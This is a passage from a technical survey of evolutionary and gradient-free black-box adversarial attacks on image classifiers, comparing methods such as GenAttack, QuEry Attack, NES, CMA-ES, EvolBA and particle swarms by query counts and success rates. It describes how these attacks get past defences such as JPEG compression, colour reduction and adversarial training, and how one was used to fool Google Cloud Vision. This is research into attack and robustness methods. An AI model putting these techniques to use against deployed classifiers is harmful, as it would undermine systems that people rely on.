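Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time up and down, which takes two queries per value. The query counts are medians over successful attacks.

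| Dataset | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries | ZOO success | ZOO queries | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 2,126 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 2,568 times |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 237 times |

The first two savings depend heavily on how one counts ZOO's queries. *AutoZOOM* (2018), which introduces a faster gradient-estimating attack, counts them only until ZOO first fools the network. Depending on the settings, ZOO then averages 13,325 to 35,738 queries on MNIST and 10,015 to 25,538 on CIFAR-10. GenAttack's medians are 12 to 36 times lower than these averages, not 2,000 times. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians and the two papers measure distortion differently. The 2,000-fold figure is probably so much larger because ZOO keeps refining its image after the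 first success, while GenAttack stops there.

The ImageNet saving is better supported, because *AutoZOOM* also reports that ZOO needed more than 2.2 million queries to reach its first success. However, ZOO is a weak baseline on large images because it tests pixel values individually. Alzantot and colleagues also compared GenAttack with two attacks that estimate the gradient from random changes to the whole image. On Inception-v3, GenAttack needed 11,081 queries, AutoZOOM 13,099 and a method by Ilyas and co-workers 14,737. This saving of 15% to 25% is a fairer measure of GenAttack's advantage over the gradient-estimation attacks of its time.

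### QuEry Attack and its striped start

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, handled the size of the search space differently. Their untargeted QuEry Attack borrows its starting pattern and its mutation from Square Attack, the random search that recolours squares. Each candidate starts as the original image overlaid with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts a colour channel by +ε or −ε, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such stripes. The mutation shifts a randomly placed square of pixels by the same amount in each colour channel.

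The rest is a conventional genetic algorithm with a population of 70. The attack minimises a fitness equal to the margin plus the L2 length of the change. To choose a parent, it holds a tournament, drawing 25 candidates at random and taking the one with the lowest fitness. Negative fitness values cause no trouble because only the candidates' ranking matters. For crossover, it lays out each parent's pixels in a row and swaps a segment between the two rows.

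Lapid and colleagues attacked 200 images per network and found that their method usually needed fewer queries than Square Attack. On Inception-v3 with ε = 24/255, their method needed a median of 1 query, compared with 5 for Square Attack.

A median of one query means that, for at least half of the images, the first striped candidate fooled the network before any selection, crossover or mutation. Evolution begins only after the attack has scored the first generation, which takes 70 queries. At budgets of 12/255 and above, QuEry Attack's median query counts on ImageNet were between 1 and 22 for all three networks, so for most images the attack was a random search through stripe patterns. Lapid and colleagues remark that the stripes proved highly potent and that some attacks succeeded during initialisation.

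The smallest budget, 6/255, is the better test of evolution, because all the medians there exceed 70:

| Dataset and network | QuEry Attack success | QuEry Attack queries | Square Attack success | Square Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
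| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

QuEry Attack and Square Attack perform about equally well on ImageNet. QuEry Attack looks better on CIFAR-10, but the Square Attack results there seem wrong. Square Attack's success rate against Inception-v3 fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as the budget grew from 6/255 to 24/255. It should have risen, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. Lapid and colleagues ran Square Attack from a general-purpose software library, and they criticize the state of the field's code at length.

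ImageNet figures from Square Attack's developers support the same conclusion. At ε = 0.05 (12.75/255), Andriushchenko and colleagues report medians of 24 queries on Inception-v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16. At 12/255, Lapid and colleagues measured 32, 26 and 5 for Square Attack, and 22, 13 and 1 for their own QuEry Attack. The image samples and budgets differ slightly, but by its developers' figures Square Attack is as fast as QuEry Attack at this budget.

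Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested how much the stripes and squares each contribute without a population, by attacking ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Starting from stripes instead of random noise reduced the median number of queries from 26 to 11, but the mean only from 91 to 73, so the stripes help most with images that are easy to attack anyway. The squares matter more for difficult images. Scattering the same number of changed pixels across the image instead of grouping them in a square raised the mean from 73 to 339.

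Most of QuEry Attack's efficiency therefore probably comes from the two borrowed ideas, and little from breeding. Lapid and colleagues did not test this directly by running their attack with a population of one or without crossover. A population does have a practical advantage that query counts don't reflect, because the attacker can send all 70 candidates to the network at the same time, whereas Square Attack needs the answer to each query before it can choose the next.

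### Genetic algorithms against defended networks

Neither attack uses gradients, so gradient masking should not stop them. Alzantot and colleagues tested this with defences that alter the image before the network receives it, such as reducing the number of colour levels or compressing the image as a JPEG. Both involve rounding, which has no useful gradient.

On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images against the reduced colour levels and 89% against JPEG compression, although its budget in the JPEG test was three times the usual size (0.15 instead of 0.05). ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%. ZOO doesn't need the true gradient either, but it relies on tiny changes to single pixel values, and rounding probably erases many of them, whereas GenAttack makes larger changes to many values at once.

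A third defence drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the network's scores vary from one query to the next. GenAttack averaged the fitness over 32 queries per candidate and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again with a budget of 0.15. It took a median of 5,888 evaluations of 32 queries each, or about 188,000 queries. The defence also cut the network's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 40% unless the network was retrained on such reconstructions.

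These results show that a black-box attacker can get past masked gradients, but not that gradients are useless against such defences. Alzantot and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker can ignore the rounding step when computing the gradient, and that this works well.

GenAttack also worked against a version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples made on other networks, a defence designed to stop transfer attacks. It succeeded on 95% of images with a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as for the undefended network. The result shows that resistance to transferred images is a poor guide to resistance against an attacker who can query the network. GenAttack did not expose a weakness that gradient-based attacks had missed, because Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on all of the images.

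QuEry Attack had similar success against image transformations. With ε = 6/255 on ImageNet, it fooled Inception-v3 on 99.5% of images, whether the defence was JPEG compression, colour reduction or smoothing. It needed fewer queries against colour reduction and smoothing (medians of 145 and 144) than against the undefended network (276).

Adversarially trained networks were harder to attack. Against one on CIFAR-10, Lapid and colleagues succeeded on 85.0% of images with ε = 12/255, using a median of 487 queries. On ImageNet, they succeeded on 93.5% with ε = 6/255, using a median of 1,187. Both values of ε are larger than those researchers usually use to train and rank such networks, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so these success rates are little evidence of how robust the networks are within the usual limits.

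### Pursuing two goals at once

An attacker wants the network to be wrong and the change to the image to be small, and these goals conflict. QuEry Attack adds measures of the two into a single fitness value, so the attacker must decide beforehand how much distortion to accept for a lower margin. A multi-objective algorithm avoids this decision by keeping a range of compromises.

Suppose candidate A lowers the probability of the true class to 0.10 with a change of L2 length 5, B lowers it to 0.40 with a length of 2, and C lowers it to 0.50 with a length of 3. B beats C on both measures, so the algorithm can discard C. Neither A nor B beats the other on both measures, so it keeps A and B. The candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures form the Pareto front. At the end, the attacker picks the smallest change on the front that fools the network.

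Suzuki and co-workers first used such an algorithm for adversarial attacks, with good results on small images. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ImageNet with an attack called LMOA. The main problem was again the number of genes, which LMOA reduces in two steps.

First, they used SqueezeNet, a small network under the attacker's control, to compute which regions of the image matter for its classification, and restricted the attack to those pixels. LMOA therefore needs a source model, though not to compute the perturbation itself. Second, they chose an evolutionary algorithm built for problems in which most variables should stay at zero. Each candidate consists of a mask that selects pixels and a list of changes to make to them. Two small neural networks learn compressed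 versions of both from the best candidates so far, and the algorithm then does part of the breeding in the compressed space.

LMOA reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 to 0% on 2,000 ImageNet images, using 50 candidates and 200 generations, or 10,000 queries. But the comparison with other attacks is not very informative, because they changed the images by very different amounts. Against ResNet-101, LMOA's changes had an average L2 length of 3.96, compared with 0.70 for FGSM, which left the accuracy at 20%. FGSM might have done much better with changes as large as LMOA's. Boundary Attack's changes were smaller still, at 0.036, but the network supposedly still classified 30% of its images correctly, which is strange because Boundary Attack only accepts images the network gets wrong.

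LMOA is more similar to Suzuki's method, since both are multi-objective, but the comparison covers only 30 images. Suzuki's attack reduced accuracy to 6.67% on ResNet-101 and 16.67% on Inception-v3, with visible noise across the whole picture. LMOA reduced accuracy to 0% on both models and concentrated its changes on the main object.

Wang, Yin and colleagues also varied parts of LMOA. Two standard multi-objective algorithms also fooled the networks, but with larger changes to the images. The noise became more visible when they removed the restriction to important regions, and when they started from full-strength random noise instead of noise scaled down to a fifth. Each test used only one or two images, so the results don't prove that every part is necessary.

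### Evolving points in a generator's latent space

A more radical way to shrink the search is to evolve the inputs to an image generator instead of pixels. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator learns to turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic image. The set of all such lists is its latent space. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved these lists, which have 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. They specified the class of each generated image and counted an attack as successful if the classifier assigned the image to a different class.

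This method has no original image, so no norm or perturbation budget applies. It can change the shape of a digit or the pose of an animal, and such changes would be very large in any of the usual norms. The method is closer to that of Nguyen and colleagues, except that its generator is meant to keep the image recognisable.

They tried two fitness functions, both of which the search maximises. With p₁ and p₂ as the classifier's two highest probabilities and p_y as the probability of the class that the generator was told to draw, they are:

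f₁ = 1 − p₁

f₂ = [1 − (p₁ − p₂)] + [1 − p_y]

The first function, f₁, rewards only uncertainty in the classifier's output. Suppose the generator draws a cat and the classifier gives 0.70 to cat, 0.20 to fox and 0.10 to dog, so f₁ is 0.30. If the classifier instead gives 0.05 to cat, 0.90 to fox and 0.05 to dog, the attack has succeeded, but f₁ falls to 0.10. The second function scores the first image 0.80 and the successful one 1.10, because it also rewards a low probability for cat.

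The second function was more successful, producing errors on 35% of the MNIST images and 75% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 24% and 58% for the first. The rate varied widely between digits. Of about 150,000 images generated for each digit, the classifier misread 108,399 of the threes but only 1,698 of the nines.

These percentages are not comparable with GenAttack's success rates. GenAttack's 96.5% on CIFAR-10 is the share of photographs for which it found an adversarial example, while Nesmachnow and Toutouh's 75% is the share of all images generated during the search that the classifier got wrong. They compare this figure with rates from other work, including the 25% to 30% from Clare and Correia's earlier latent-space attack (2023). That attack used a different fitness function, which measured how close an image was to real data, and checked only afterwards whether the images fooled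 the classifier.

A bigger doubt is whether the images are adversarial. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all of them correctly, but they generated millions and describe no test with human participants. A generator set to produce a three will sometimes produce something closer to a nine. A search that rewards classifier errors will favour these images, even though the classifier may have labelled them correctly. The printed samples look convincing, but they cannot show how many of the millions the classifier really got wrong.

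Their comparison with a simpler search is more useful because both methods used the same generator, fitness function and number of evaluations. On MNIST, the evolutionary algorithm found 523,273 misclassified images, 28% more than the 410,017 found by a local search that mutates one candidate and restarts when it gets stuck. On CIFAR-10, it found 2,990,348, 36% more than the local search's 2,193,465. This is better evidence for breeding than QuEry Attack provides, but it measures the number of errors, not their variety. A population concentrated around one weak spot will generate many similar images, each counted as a separate success.

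## Evolution strategies and their link to gradient estimation

Genetic algorithms such as GenAttack keep a set of candidate images and breed the next set from them. An evolution strategy instead keeps a single point, the mean. In each generation, it creates a new population by adding random noise of typical size σ to the mean, scores these samples, moves the mean towards the better ones and discards the samples. If the two best samples are (0.60, 0.50) and (0.60, 0.40), a strategy that weights them equally moves the mean to (0.60, 0.45).

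The smallest evolution strategy, the (1+1)-ES, draws one sample per generation and moves to it if it scores at least as well as the current point. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) used a version that doubles σ after a success and divides it by the fourth root of 2 after a failure. One success cancels four failures, so σ stays roughly constant when one sample in five succeeds.

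Roith and colleagues also class Square Attack, the strongest simple rival in the earlier sections, as a (1+1)-ES because it keeps one image and accepts a random change only if the change helps. By that definition, comparisons with Square Attack test the value of a population rather than of variation and selection in general.

### Estimating a gradient from samples

*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) are a family of methods that treat the population as a probability distribution. They shift this distribution in the direction that raises expected fitness (*Natural Evolution Strategies*, 2011). *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) applies the simplest member of the family to images. The attack samples from a normal distribution centered on the current image x, keeps σ fixed, and updates only the mean.

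Let F be the score the attacker wants to raise, and let u be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per pixel value. The method raises the average score of the samples:

J(x) = E[F(x + σu)]

A sample z = x + σu has a probability density π(z) proportional to exp(−|z − x|² / 2σ²). To find out how J changes with x, differentiate under the integral, and use the fact that the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π:

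∇J(x) = ∫ F(z) ∇ₓπ(z) dz = ∫ F(z) π(z) ∇ₓ log π(z) dz

For the normal distribution, ∇ₓ log π(z) is (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u]

The right-hand side contains no derivative of F, only its values, which an attacker can get from queries. Replacing the average with n samples gives the NES estimate:

g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

For small σ, F(x + σu) is close to F(x) + σ∇F(x)·u. The constant term F(x) contributes nothing to the gradient estimate on average, but it adds a lot of noise when there are few samples. Ilyas and colleagues cancel this term by drawing the samples in opposite pairs, u and −u.

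Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and σ is 0.1. Near this image the score happens to be F = 0.30 + 2(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5), so the true gradient is (2, −1). The attacker doesn't know this formula and sends four samples to the model:

| u | Image sent | F | F · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.60, 0.55) | 0.45 | (0.450, 0.225) |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.40, 0.45) | 0.15 | (−0.150, −0.075) |
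| (0.5, −1.5) | (0.55, 0.35) | 0.55 | (0.275, −0.825) |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | (0.45, 0.65) | 0.05 | (−0.025, 0.075) |

The last column adds up to (0.55, −0.60). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives g = (1.375, −1.5). Both components of g have the correct sign but the wrong magnitude.

### A gradient attack without the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with g in place of the true gradient. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so in the example it would take the same step as a white-box attacker, raising the first pixel and lowering the second. A different random draw can give a wrong sign. With the pairs ±(1, 0) and ±(1, 1), the same calculation gives (1.5, 0.5), and PGD would raise the second pixel instead of lowering it.

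On real images, each estimate is far less accurate than this. Inception-v3 takes 268,203 input values, and 50 samples in opposite pairs test only 25 directions in that space. The cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is then typically about 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. The attack still works because the errors of successive estimates are unrelated and partly cancel, while the small correct components add up.

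Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each. They succeeded on 99.2% with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 samples. Estimating the gradient one input value at a time would take 536,406 queries for a single step. GenAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm instead of estimating gradients, had only a slightly lower median for the same kind of attack on this network.

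Ilyas and colleagues also attacked models that return less information. If the model returns only its top label and that label's probability, the attack starts from a photograph of the target class and alternates between moving closer to the original image and raising the target's probability. It succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. If the model returns only the label, the attack makes many copies of the image with small random noise and uses the fraction that keep the target label in place of the probability. This worked on 90% of 100 images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. Ilyas and colleagues used the first method to make Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers as a dog, with ε = 0.1.

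They describe their technique as more similar to gradient-based attacks than to evolutionary algorithms. Yet the same step moves the mean of a population towards its fitter members, which is the definition of an evolution strategy. The two families differ in degree. With many samples and a small σ, g approaches the true gradient. With a larger σ, it becomes the gradient of a blurred version of the score. Blurring removes bumps much narrower than σ, so the search can pass over small obstacles that would stop PGD.

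The σ of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used is a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so there is hardly any blur. Their attack probably shares most of the weaknesses of a gradient attack, including trouble with defences that round pixel values. Other methods deliberately combine the two approaches, such as the memetic algorithms described by Dong and colleagues, which keep a population for diversity and improve its members individually, with gradients where available.

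### CMA-ES and the size of its matrix

The NES attack spreads its samples equally in all directions. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns which directions are worth exploring. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) calls it the most popular and efficient evolution strategy.

CMA-ES draws its samples from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The matrix C has a row and a column for every variable. Its diagonal entries determine how widely each variable spreads, and the other entries determine which variables tend to change together. After each generation, CMA-ES updates C using the steps that led to the best samples. Leaving out one term, the rule that Meunier and colleagues give is

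C ← (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ

Here yᵢ is the step from the mean to the i-th best sample, divided by σ; wᵢ is that sample's weight; and c is a learning rate. The omitted term does the same for the overall direction in which the mean has been moving.

Suppose C starts as the identity matrix, c is 0.2, and the two best steps are (1, 1) and (2, 1) with equal weights. The new C has rows (1.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.0). The next samples will spread more widely in the first pixel and tend to raise or lower both pixels together.

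A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 variables, so the covariance matrix C would have about 22.7 billion entries and take up roughly 90 gigabytes in single precision. CMA-ES also has to compute the square root of this matrix to draw its samples. Even with enough memory, an attack limited to 10,000 queries could not estimate that many entries reliably.

One solution is to keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which leaves 150,528 entries. This diagonal CMA-ES can still learn that one pixel matters more than another, but not that two pixels should change together.

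Tiling instead reduces the number of variables by dividing the image into a grid of squares and applying the same change to every pixel within a square. With 50 tiles along each side and three colours, there are 7,500 variables, and the full matrix shrinks to about 56 million entries. The idea comes from work by Ilyas and co-workers, who noticed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

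### What tiling and CMA-ES achieve on ImageNet

Meunier and colleagues tested several optimisers on tiled changes to ImageNet images. They wrote each change as ε · tanh(τ), which always lies between −ε and +ε, so the optimiser could search freely over τ without exceeding the budget. The best changes usually lie at or near the edge of the budget, which tanh reaches only as τ goes to infinity. They argue that this favours methods that can take large steps, such as a (1+1)-ES that draws its noise from a Cauchy distribution, where extreme values are common.

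The table shows Meunier and colleagues' results against Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and 50 tiles per side for the tiled methods. They allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The parsimonious attack, which they considered the best earlier method, changes every value by exactly +ε or −ε and searches over the combinations. Bandits is a gradient-estimation attack that also uses tiles.

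| Method | Untargeted success | Mean / median queries | Targeted success | Mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 / 222 | 100% | 7,184 / 5,116 |
| Bandits | 95.1% | 995 / 249 | 92.5% | 25,341 / 18,053 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 510 / 63 | 83.2% | 9,789 / 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 / 191 | 94.0% | 6,768 / 3,797 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 / 259 | 100% | 6,662 / 4,692 |
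| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 699 / 149 | not given | not given |
| Random search | 38.2% | 527 / 5 | not given | not given |

Full CMA-ES was the most reliable, and its lead over the diagonal version was larger in the targeted attack, where knowing which tiles to change together seems to matter more. It also took much longer to run. Its advantage over the parsimonious attack disappeared at the smaller budget of ε = 0.01, where the untargeted success rates were 80.4% and 80.3%.

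Random search isolates the contribution of the tiles. It needed a median of only five queries when it succeeded, and Meunier and colleagues found that even a single random tiled pattern often fools a network. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks they tested. But random search failed on more than 60% of the images, and CMA-ES succeeded on almost all of those. This is much clearer evidence for adaptive search than the results of QuEry Attack, where the striped starting pattern accounted for most of the success.

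The ranking of the optimisers is also the reverse of the one for single-pixel attacks, where differential evolution did far better than NES because the score has little structure to learn from. In tile attacks, the score changes more smoothly with the strength of a tile, so learning a direction is useful.

Square Attack is more efficient than any of these methods. Roith and colleagues cite published results for it on Inception-v3 at the same ε, with a failure rate of 0.3% and a mean of 197 queries, less than a third of what full CMA-ES needed.

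Meunier and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/256. Full CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images within 20,000 queries and the parsimonious attack on 42%, compared with 36% for PGD. Gradient-free search therefore found adversarial examples that PGD missed. However, PGD took only 20 steps, and more steps or several random starts might have found them too.

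### EvoBA, a simple baseline

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) is a much simpler evolution strategy, designed as a baseline for other attacks. It needs the model's probability for the true class and aims to change few pixels. In each generation it picks a random pixel, makes several copies of the current image (15 to 30 in the best-known settings), and gives that pixel a different random colour in each copy. The copy with the lowest probability for the true class becomes the new current image.

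EvoBA does not check whether a copy is better than its parent, so every generation leaves one more pixel changed, whether or not the change helped. The published ImageNet averages agree with this. EvoBA needed 1,242 queries at 15 per generation, or about 83 generations, and changed 247 colour values, or about 82 pixels.

EvoBA fooled a ResNet-50 on all 50 ImageNet images tested. The obvious competitor is SimBA, which goes through the pixels in random order, shifts each by a fixed amount, and keeps the shift if the probability of the true class falls. The most efficient version of SimBA has a reported success rate of 97.8% with 1,283 queries, so EvoBA's saving on ImageNet is negligible. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks always succeeded, EvoBA needed 179 queries and SimBA 207. EvoBA also changed only 18 values, compared with SimBA's 99, although SimBA was designed to keep the L2 norm of the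 perturbation small, not the number of changed values.

Ilie and colleagues also ran a random attack that restarts from the original CIFAR-10 image after every failure. It succeeded on 69.5% of images and outperformed EvoBA for budgets below 112 queries, because it changes many pixels at once. EvoBA's advantage comes from the harder images, where building on earlier changes helps. GreedyPixel, which also builds up its changes one pixel at a time, needed fewer queries than EvoBA against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet but changed more pixels.

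### Evolution strategies that see only labels

Like other decision-based attacks, an evolution strategy that sees only labels can rank misclassified images by their distance from the original. Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, used diagonal CMA-ES for this. Despite the name, EvolBA is unrelated to EvoBA. It works as follows:

1. Start from random noise that the model misclassifies, and use binary search to find the point on the line to the original photograph where the label changes.
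2. Draw 117 samples around this point and query each one.
3. Combine the samples into a direction. Steps that keep the wrong label count positively, with more weight for those closer to the original, and steps that restore the correct label count with a reversed sign.
4. Move in this direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.
5. Use binary search again to move towards the original, then return to step 2.

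If every sample had the same weight and the covariance stayed fixed, step 3 would produce the NES gradient estimate for a score of +1 when the label is wrong and −1 when it is right. EvolBA is therefore also close to gradient estimation. Its main rival, HopSkipJumpAttack, estimates the gradient at the boundary from random samples.

Tajima and Ono compared the average L2 length of the changes on 50 ImageNet images after 30,000 queries. Smaller is better.

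| Network | EvolBA | HopSkipJumpAttack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

EvolBA beat Boundary Attack on every network, but it was only slightly better than HopSkipJumpAttack on two and worse on ResNet-50. On Inception-v3, HopSkipJumpAttack evidently failed on many images and did so much worse than the older Boundary Attack that there may have been a problem with the set-up. On the other three networks, HopSkipJumpAttack did better than EvolBA when query budgets were small. Tajima and Ono narrowed this small-budget gap by starting the search from the original photograph with its fine detail replaced by that of a fractal. On ResNet-50, this cut the average perturbation length after 2,000 queries from 23.88 to about 17.7, but the benefit had disappeared by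 30,000 queries.

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, reduced the number of queries that CMA-ES needs. Their attack, DACES, starts at the original photograph and quickly increases σ until a sample is misclassified. While the population is far from the boundary, DACES queries only the sample closest to the original and assumes the others are misclassified too. It queries more of the population as the samples approach the boundary. This selective querying allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries. On ImageNet, DACES combines diagonal CMA-ES with a coarse grid like the one used in tiling.

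Duwe and colleagues measured the size of the changes over the whole course of each attack. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks, the DACES total was 21% lower than that of HopSkipJumpAttack, the next best method from earlier work. But CGBA, an attack based on the geometry of the boundary, did about twice as well as DACES on the vision transformer, and both CGBA and HopSkipJumpAttack had better averages than DACES on CIFAR-100. DACES took 25 seconds per image on ImageNet, three times as fast as CGBA, because a graphics processor can evaluate its samples together.

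The strongest argument for using DACES is that it succeeds on different images from the other attacks. The smallest change that any attack found for each ImageNet image has an average L2 norm of 1.44 with DACES in the set and 2.26 without it. Duwe and colleagues did not compare DACES with EvolBA, so it is unclear which of these two label-only versions of CMA-ES is better.

### Consensus-based optimization

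The weighted average towards which the candidates drift in consensus-based optimization, or CBO, is called the consensus point. For a loss f that the attacker wants to lower, it is

c = Σ xᵢ exp(−αf(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(−αf(xᵢ))

A larger α gives the best candidates more weight. With α = 1 and two candidates whose losses are 1 and 3, the first has 88% of the weight and the second has 12%. Each candidate also makes a random move, which is larger for candidates further from the consensus point, so the search becomes finer as the population contracts.

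Roith and colleagues connect this method to evolution strategies through a variant called consensus hopping. The candidates jump straight to the consensus point c, and the next population spreads around it with a fixed σ. This is an evolution strategy with mean c. The only important difference from NES is that the weights are proportional to exp(−αf) and sum to 1.

They prove that both methods approximate gradient steps. With suitably chosen settings and a small step size τ, each moves by τ times the gradient, uphill for NES and downhill for consensus hopping, plus an error of order τ^1.5. Halving τ halves the gradient step but cuts the bound on the error to about 35% of its previous value, so smaller steps follow the gradient more closely. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, both methods come arbitrarily close to points where the gradient is zero.

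The proof assumes infinitely many samples and a loss whose gradient changes smoothly. Real attacks use about 50 samples, and most image classifiers contain units whose slope jumps at zero. Roith and colleagues leave the case of finitely many samples open. The result covers consensus hopping but not CBO itself, whose candidates stay spread out instead of restarting from a common point.

In their experiments, NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 took 1,823 queries on average with NES and 1,833 with consensus hopping, and both always succeeded. CBO needed 494 queries, and the better version of diagonal CMA-ES needed 840. CBO probably needed fewer queries partly because it queried only 10 of its 50 candidates per step.

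CBO also needed fewer queries than NES in untargeted tiled attacks on ImageNet, averaging 417 on Inception-v3 compared with 1,388 for NES, at nearly equal success rates. Roith and colleagues call its performance in targeted attacks unsatisfactory, but their figures show this clearly only for Inception-v3, where CBO failed on 3.5% of images and NES on 1.7%. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the two methods' failure rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and CBO had the lower median query count.

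The shape of the changes mattered more than the optimiser. When Roith and colleagues let the methods move and resize 50 squares on a striped background, NES failed on 29.6% of images and CBO on 20.9%. CBO's failure rate fell to 1.2% when each mutation added a random square, as in Square Attack, compared with 0.3% for Square Attack itself.

CBO also did well on a public MNIST challenge with an adversarially trained network and ε = 0.3. With up to a million queries per image, it reduced robust accuracy to 88.53%, compared with 89.62% for PGD. Both attacks searched the same space, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples in it. But Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, and a different white-box attack to 88.0%, so the result shows a limit of that PGD attack more than an advantage of searching without gradients.

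## Particle swarms, bee colonies and grey wolves

Particle swarm optimization (PSO) is an older and better-known relative of consensus-based optimization. Kennedy and Eberhart proposed it in 1995 as a model of how flocks of birds look for food. Each candidate, called a particle, has a velocity and a record of the best position it has found.

### How a particle moves

In every round, a particle at position x with velocity v updates both:

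v′ = w·v + c₁r₁(g − x) + c₂r₂(p − x)

x′ = x + v′

Here g is the best position any particle has found so far, and p is the best this particle has found. The first term keeps part of the old velocity, so the particle tends to continue in the same direction and can escape shallow local optima. The second term pulls it towards g, and the third pulls it towards p. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ weight the three terms, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each update.

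Take an image of two pixels, both at 0.50, and a particle that has reached (0.51, 0.50) with velocity (0.04, −0.02). The swarm's best position is (0.54, 0.46) and the particle's own best is (0.49, 0.52). With w = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 2, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.25, the three terms are:

- momentum: 0.5 × (0.04, −0.02) = (0.02, −0.01)
- pull towards the swarm's best: 0.8 × (0.03, −0.04) = (0.024, −0.032)
- pull towards its own best: 0.5 × (−0.02, 0.02) = (−0.01, 0.01)

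The new velocity is their sum, (0.034, −0.032), which moves the particle to (0.544, 0.468). If the L-infinity budget is 0.04, the attack lowers the first pixel to 0.54.

The particle makes this move even if the new position is worse, but it updates p, its stored best position, only when it finds a better one. In differential evolution, by contrast, a child replaces its parent only if it is better.

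### AdversarialPSO

In *They Might NOT Be Giants*, Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019) used a swarm of 10 particles to attack small images and 20 to attack ImageNet images. Each particle starts as a copy of the image with a random subset of its values changed. A particle's fitness is the drop in the probability of the true class, minus a penalty for the L2 length of the change.

Their attack, AdversarialPSO, uses only the sign of each velocity component and moves the pixel value by a random fraction of a fixed step size. In the example above, it would raise the first pixel and lower the second, but the distances to g and p would not affect the size of either change. Mosli and colleagues point out that those distances matter only when they are large enough to change the sign.

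After each move, the attack clips every value to within a bound B of the original and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. If the best fitness has not improved for five rounds, the attack doubles both B and the step size. B starts at 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.5 on MNIST, where it is already large enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square, and one doubling removes the limit. The actual changes on MNIST were much smaller, with an average L2 length of 4.1, partly because the attack ends by shrinking unnecessary changes.

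The table shows AdversarialPSO's success rates and average queries, along with the results that Mosli and colleagues got by running GenAttack's code.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialPSO, untargeted | 96.3%, 593 | 99.6%, 1,224 | 82.0%, 2,833 |
| AdversarialPSO, targeted | 72.6%, 1,882 | 72.0%, 6,512 | not given |
| GenAttack | 94.5%, 1,801 | 98.1%, 1,360 | 74.7%, 8,590 |

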